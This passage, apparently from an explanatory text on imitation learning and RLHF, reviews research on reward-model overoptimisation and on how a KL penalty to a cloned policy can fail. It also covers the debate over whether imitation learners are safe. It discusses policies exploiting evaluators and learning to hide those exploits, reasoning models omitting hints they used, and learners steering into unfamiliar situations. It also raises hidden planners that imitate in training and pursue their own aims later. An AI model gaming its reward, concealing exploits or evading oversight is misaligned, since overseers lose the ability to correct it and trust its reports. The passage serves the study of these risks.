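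Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured such curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments would have been too expensive for this, so a large reward model stood in for the critic. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, and policies then trained on the smaller models' scores. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. The gain in true score followed

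$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d).$$

The first formula is for generating $n$ answers and picking the one with the highest predicted reward, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants differed between reward models, and larger reward models allowed greater gains. In the first formula, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. In the second, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The developer can't locate the peak from the predicted score, because it keeps rising.

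These were small models by current standards, and the stand-in critic had full information and its judgments never changed. With people or more elaborate evaluators, developers can look for exploits and correct the evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that this doesn't end the problem, because the policy then adapts to the improved evaluator. It may stop exploiting an error, or it may get better at hiding that it does. Reading the model's written reasoning helps only partly. In work by Chen and colleagues, which the survey cites, reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used, and reinforcement learning could increase their use of hints without a matching increase in mentions.

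### Staying close to a clone

Behavioural cloning doesn't train on a score, so more training only brings the clone closer to the actor and never makes it favour an action because an evaluator overrates it. The clone can still copy an actor who was exploiting an evaluator's errors, and it falls as far short of the best behaviour as the actor does.

RLHF combines the two approaches by training the policy to maximise a learned reward $r$, with a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model, usually a clone. As with exponential weighting, the best policy's probabilities are the clone's multiplied by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and rescaled to sum to one, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

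The table applies this to the three-action example, with +5 added as a fourth action. The clone gives +5 a probability of 0.001, perhaps because of an odd recording, and divides the remaining probability among the other three actions in the actor's usual proportions. The learned reward for +5 is 5, but the critic's true score for it is -3.

| Penalty λ | Probability of +5 | Average learned reward | Average true score |
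|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the clone) | 0.001 | -0.29 | -0.30 |
| 3 | 0.006 | -0.06 | -0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.94 | -0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 4.67 | -2.71 |

A strong penalty preserves the actor's bad habits, and a weak one lets the learner exploit the reward model. The best setting is in between, but to find it a developer has to ask the critic about the new behaviour, which is the only way to get the last column. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that in their experiments a penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the true score at a given distance from the original policy, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings.

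The result also depends on the clone's probabilities for very unlikely actions. If the clone gave +5 a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the average true score at $\lambda = 0.5$ would be 0.72 instead of -2.71.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for advanced learners. The developer wants the learner to avoid anything a trusted person wouldn't do, but has only a model that predicts that person. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. If the clone gives such an action a probability of 1%, the penalty for always taking it is only $\lambda \log 100 \approx 4.6\lambda$. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the person's true policy. A reward-seeking learner therefore has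 a reason to steer into unfamiliar situations, where the penalty is weakest.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain, so that its uncertainty no longer permits unusual actions. This resembles DAgger's queries to an expert and requires someone available to answer.

### Is imitation safe in itself?

If optimising a score is the dangerous part, imitation without a score might be a safe way to build even very capable AI. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that it would very probably not cause human extinction. Their argument has three premises:

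1. An advanced learner trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
2. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few humans who did so would then accept human extinction.

An imitation learner that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person on both counts and easy to tell apart from one, so its training works against that outcome. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, would still choose whatever earned the most reward, even if it understood perfectly well what people wanted. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict long-term planning agents and to treat imitation learners separately.

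David Krueger (2019) argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that a good imitation could itself be dangerous. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model biased towards simple explanations should learn something close to a planning process when it imitates them. The model is unlikely to match the person's process exactly. For example, the person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner could have aims of its own and find it useful to gain resources or avoid interference.

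Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, because small mistakes in the imitation may be harmless and developers could choose models that cannot plan. The person being imitated may also have relied on information the model lacks, in which case the model may learn something very different from the person's planning.

Cohen and Hutter answer a sharper version of the argument, in which the model predicts that people achieve their goals optimally because "optimally" is simpler than "as a human would". They reply that a model has to fit all its training data, and human behaviour is recognisably suboptimal. A model in which people act like humans in most situations but like perfect planners in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like humans. If a slightly different explanation fits the data better, training will tend to find it.

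This reply is strong where the recordings show the difference, but weaker for Krueger's own example. If every recorded task takes less than a week, a person who plans a year ahead and a planner with no time limit may take the same actions in all of them. The data then fit both explanations equally well, and which one the model learns depends on which is simpler for it. Similarly, no recording shows what a person would do with total power, so the third premise relies on what we believe about people and on the model generalising the same way.

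Cohen and Hutter also argue that a planner inside an imitator would not act on its plans. To predict an email from someone who is organising a factory, a model may have to work out a plan for the factory. That plan is an intermediate result in a calculation, and only the model's output could carry it out.

They also adapt a worry from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work on other kinds of training, that a hidden planner might imitate people perfectly during training and pursue its own aims afterwards. Their related answer is that, during training, the planner's only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually put the planner's parameters to better use. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

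The argument that pure imitation is safe covers only part of current practice. As Cohen and colleagues point out, leading language models are reinforcement learners with a penalty for departing from a predictive base model. Only the base model is a pure imitator, and the later training reintroduces a score that the model can exploit.

Neither side of the dispute considers whether the imitated person wants what the critic wants. Cohen and Hutter judge a learner by whether it can be distinguished from a human, and Krueger worries that it will depart from human behaviour. A clone that weaves across the road exactly as the recorded driver did would meet Cohen and Hutter's standard and give Krueger no cause for worry, but the critic would still turn the wheel to correct it.
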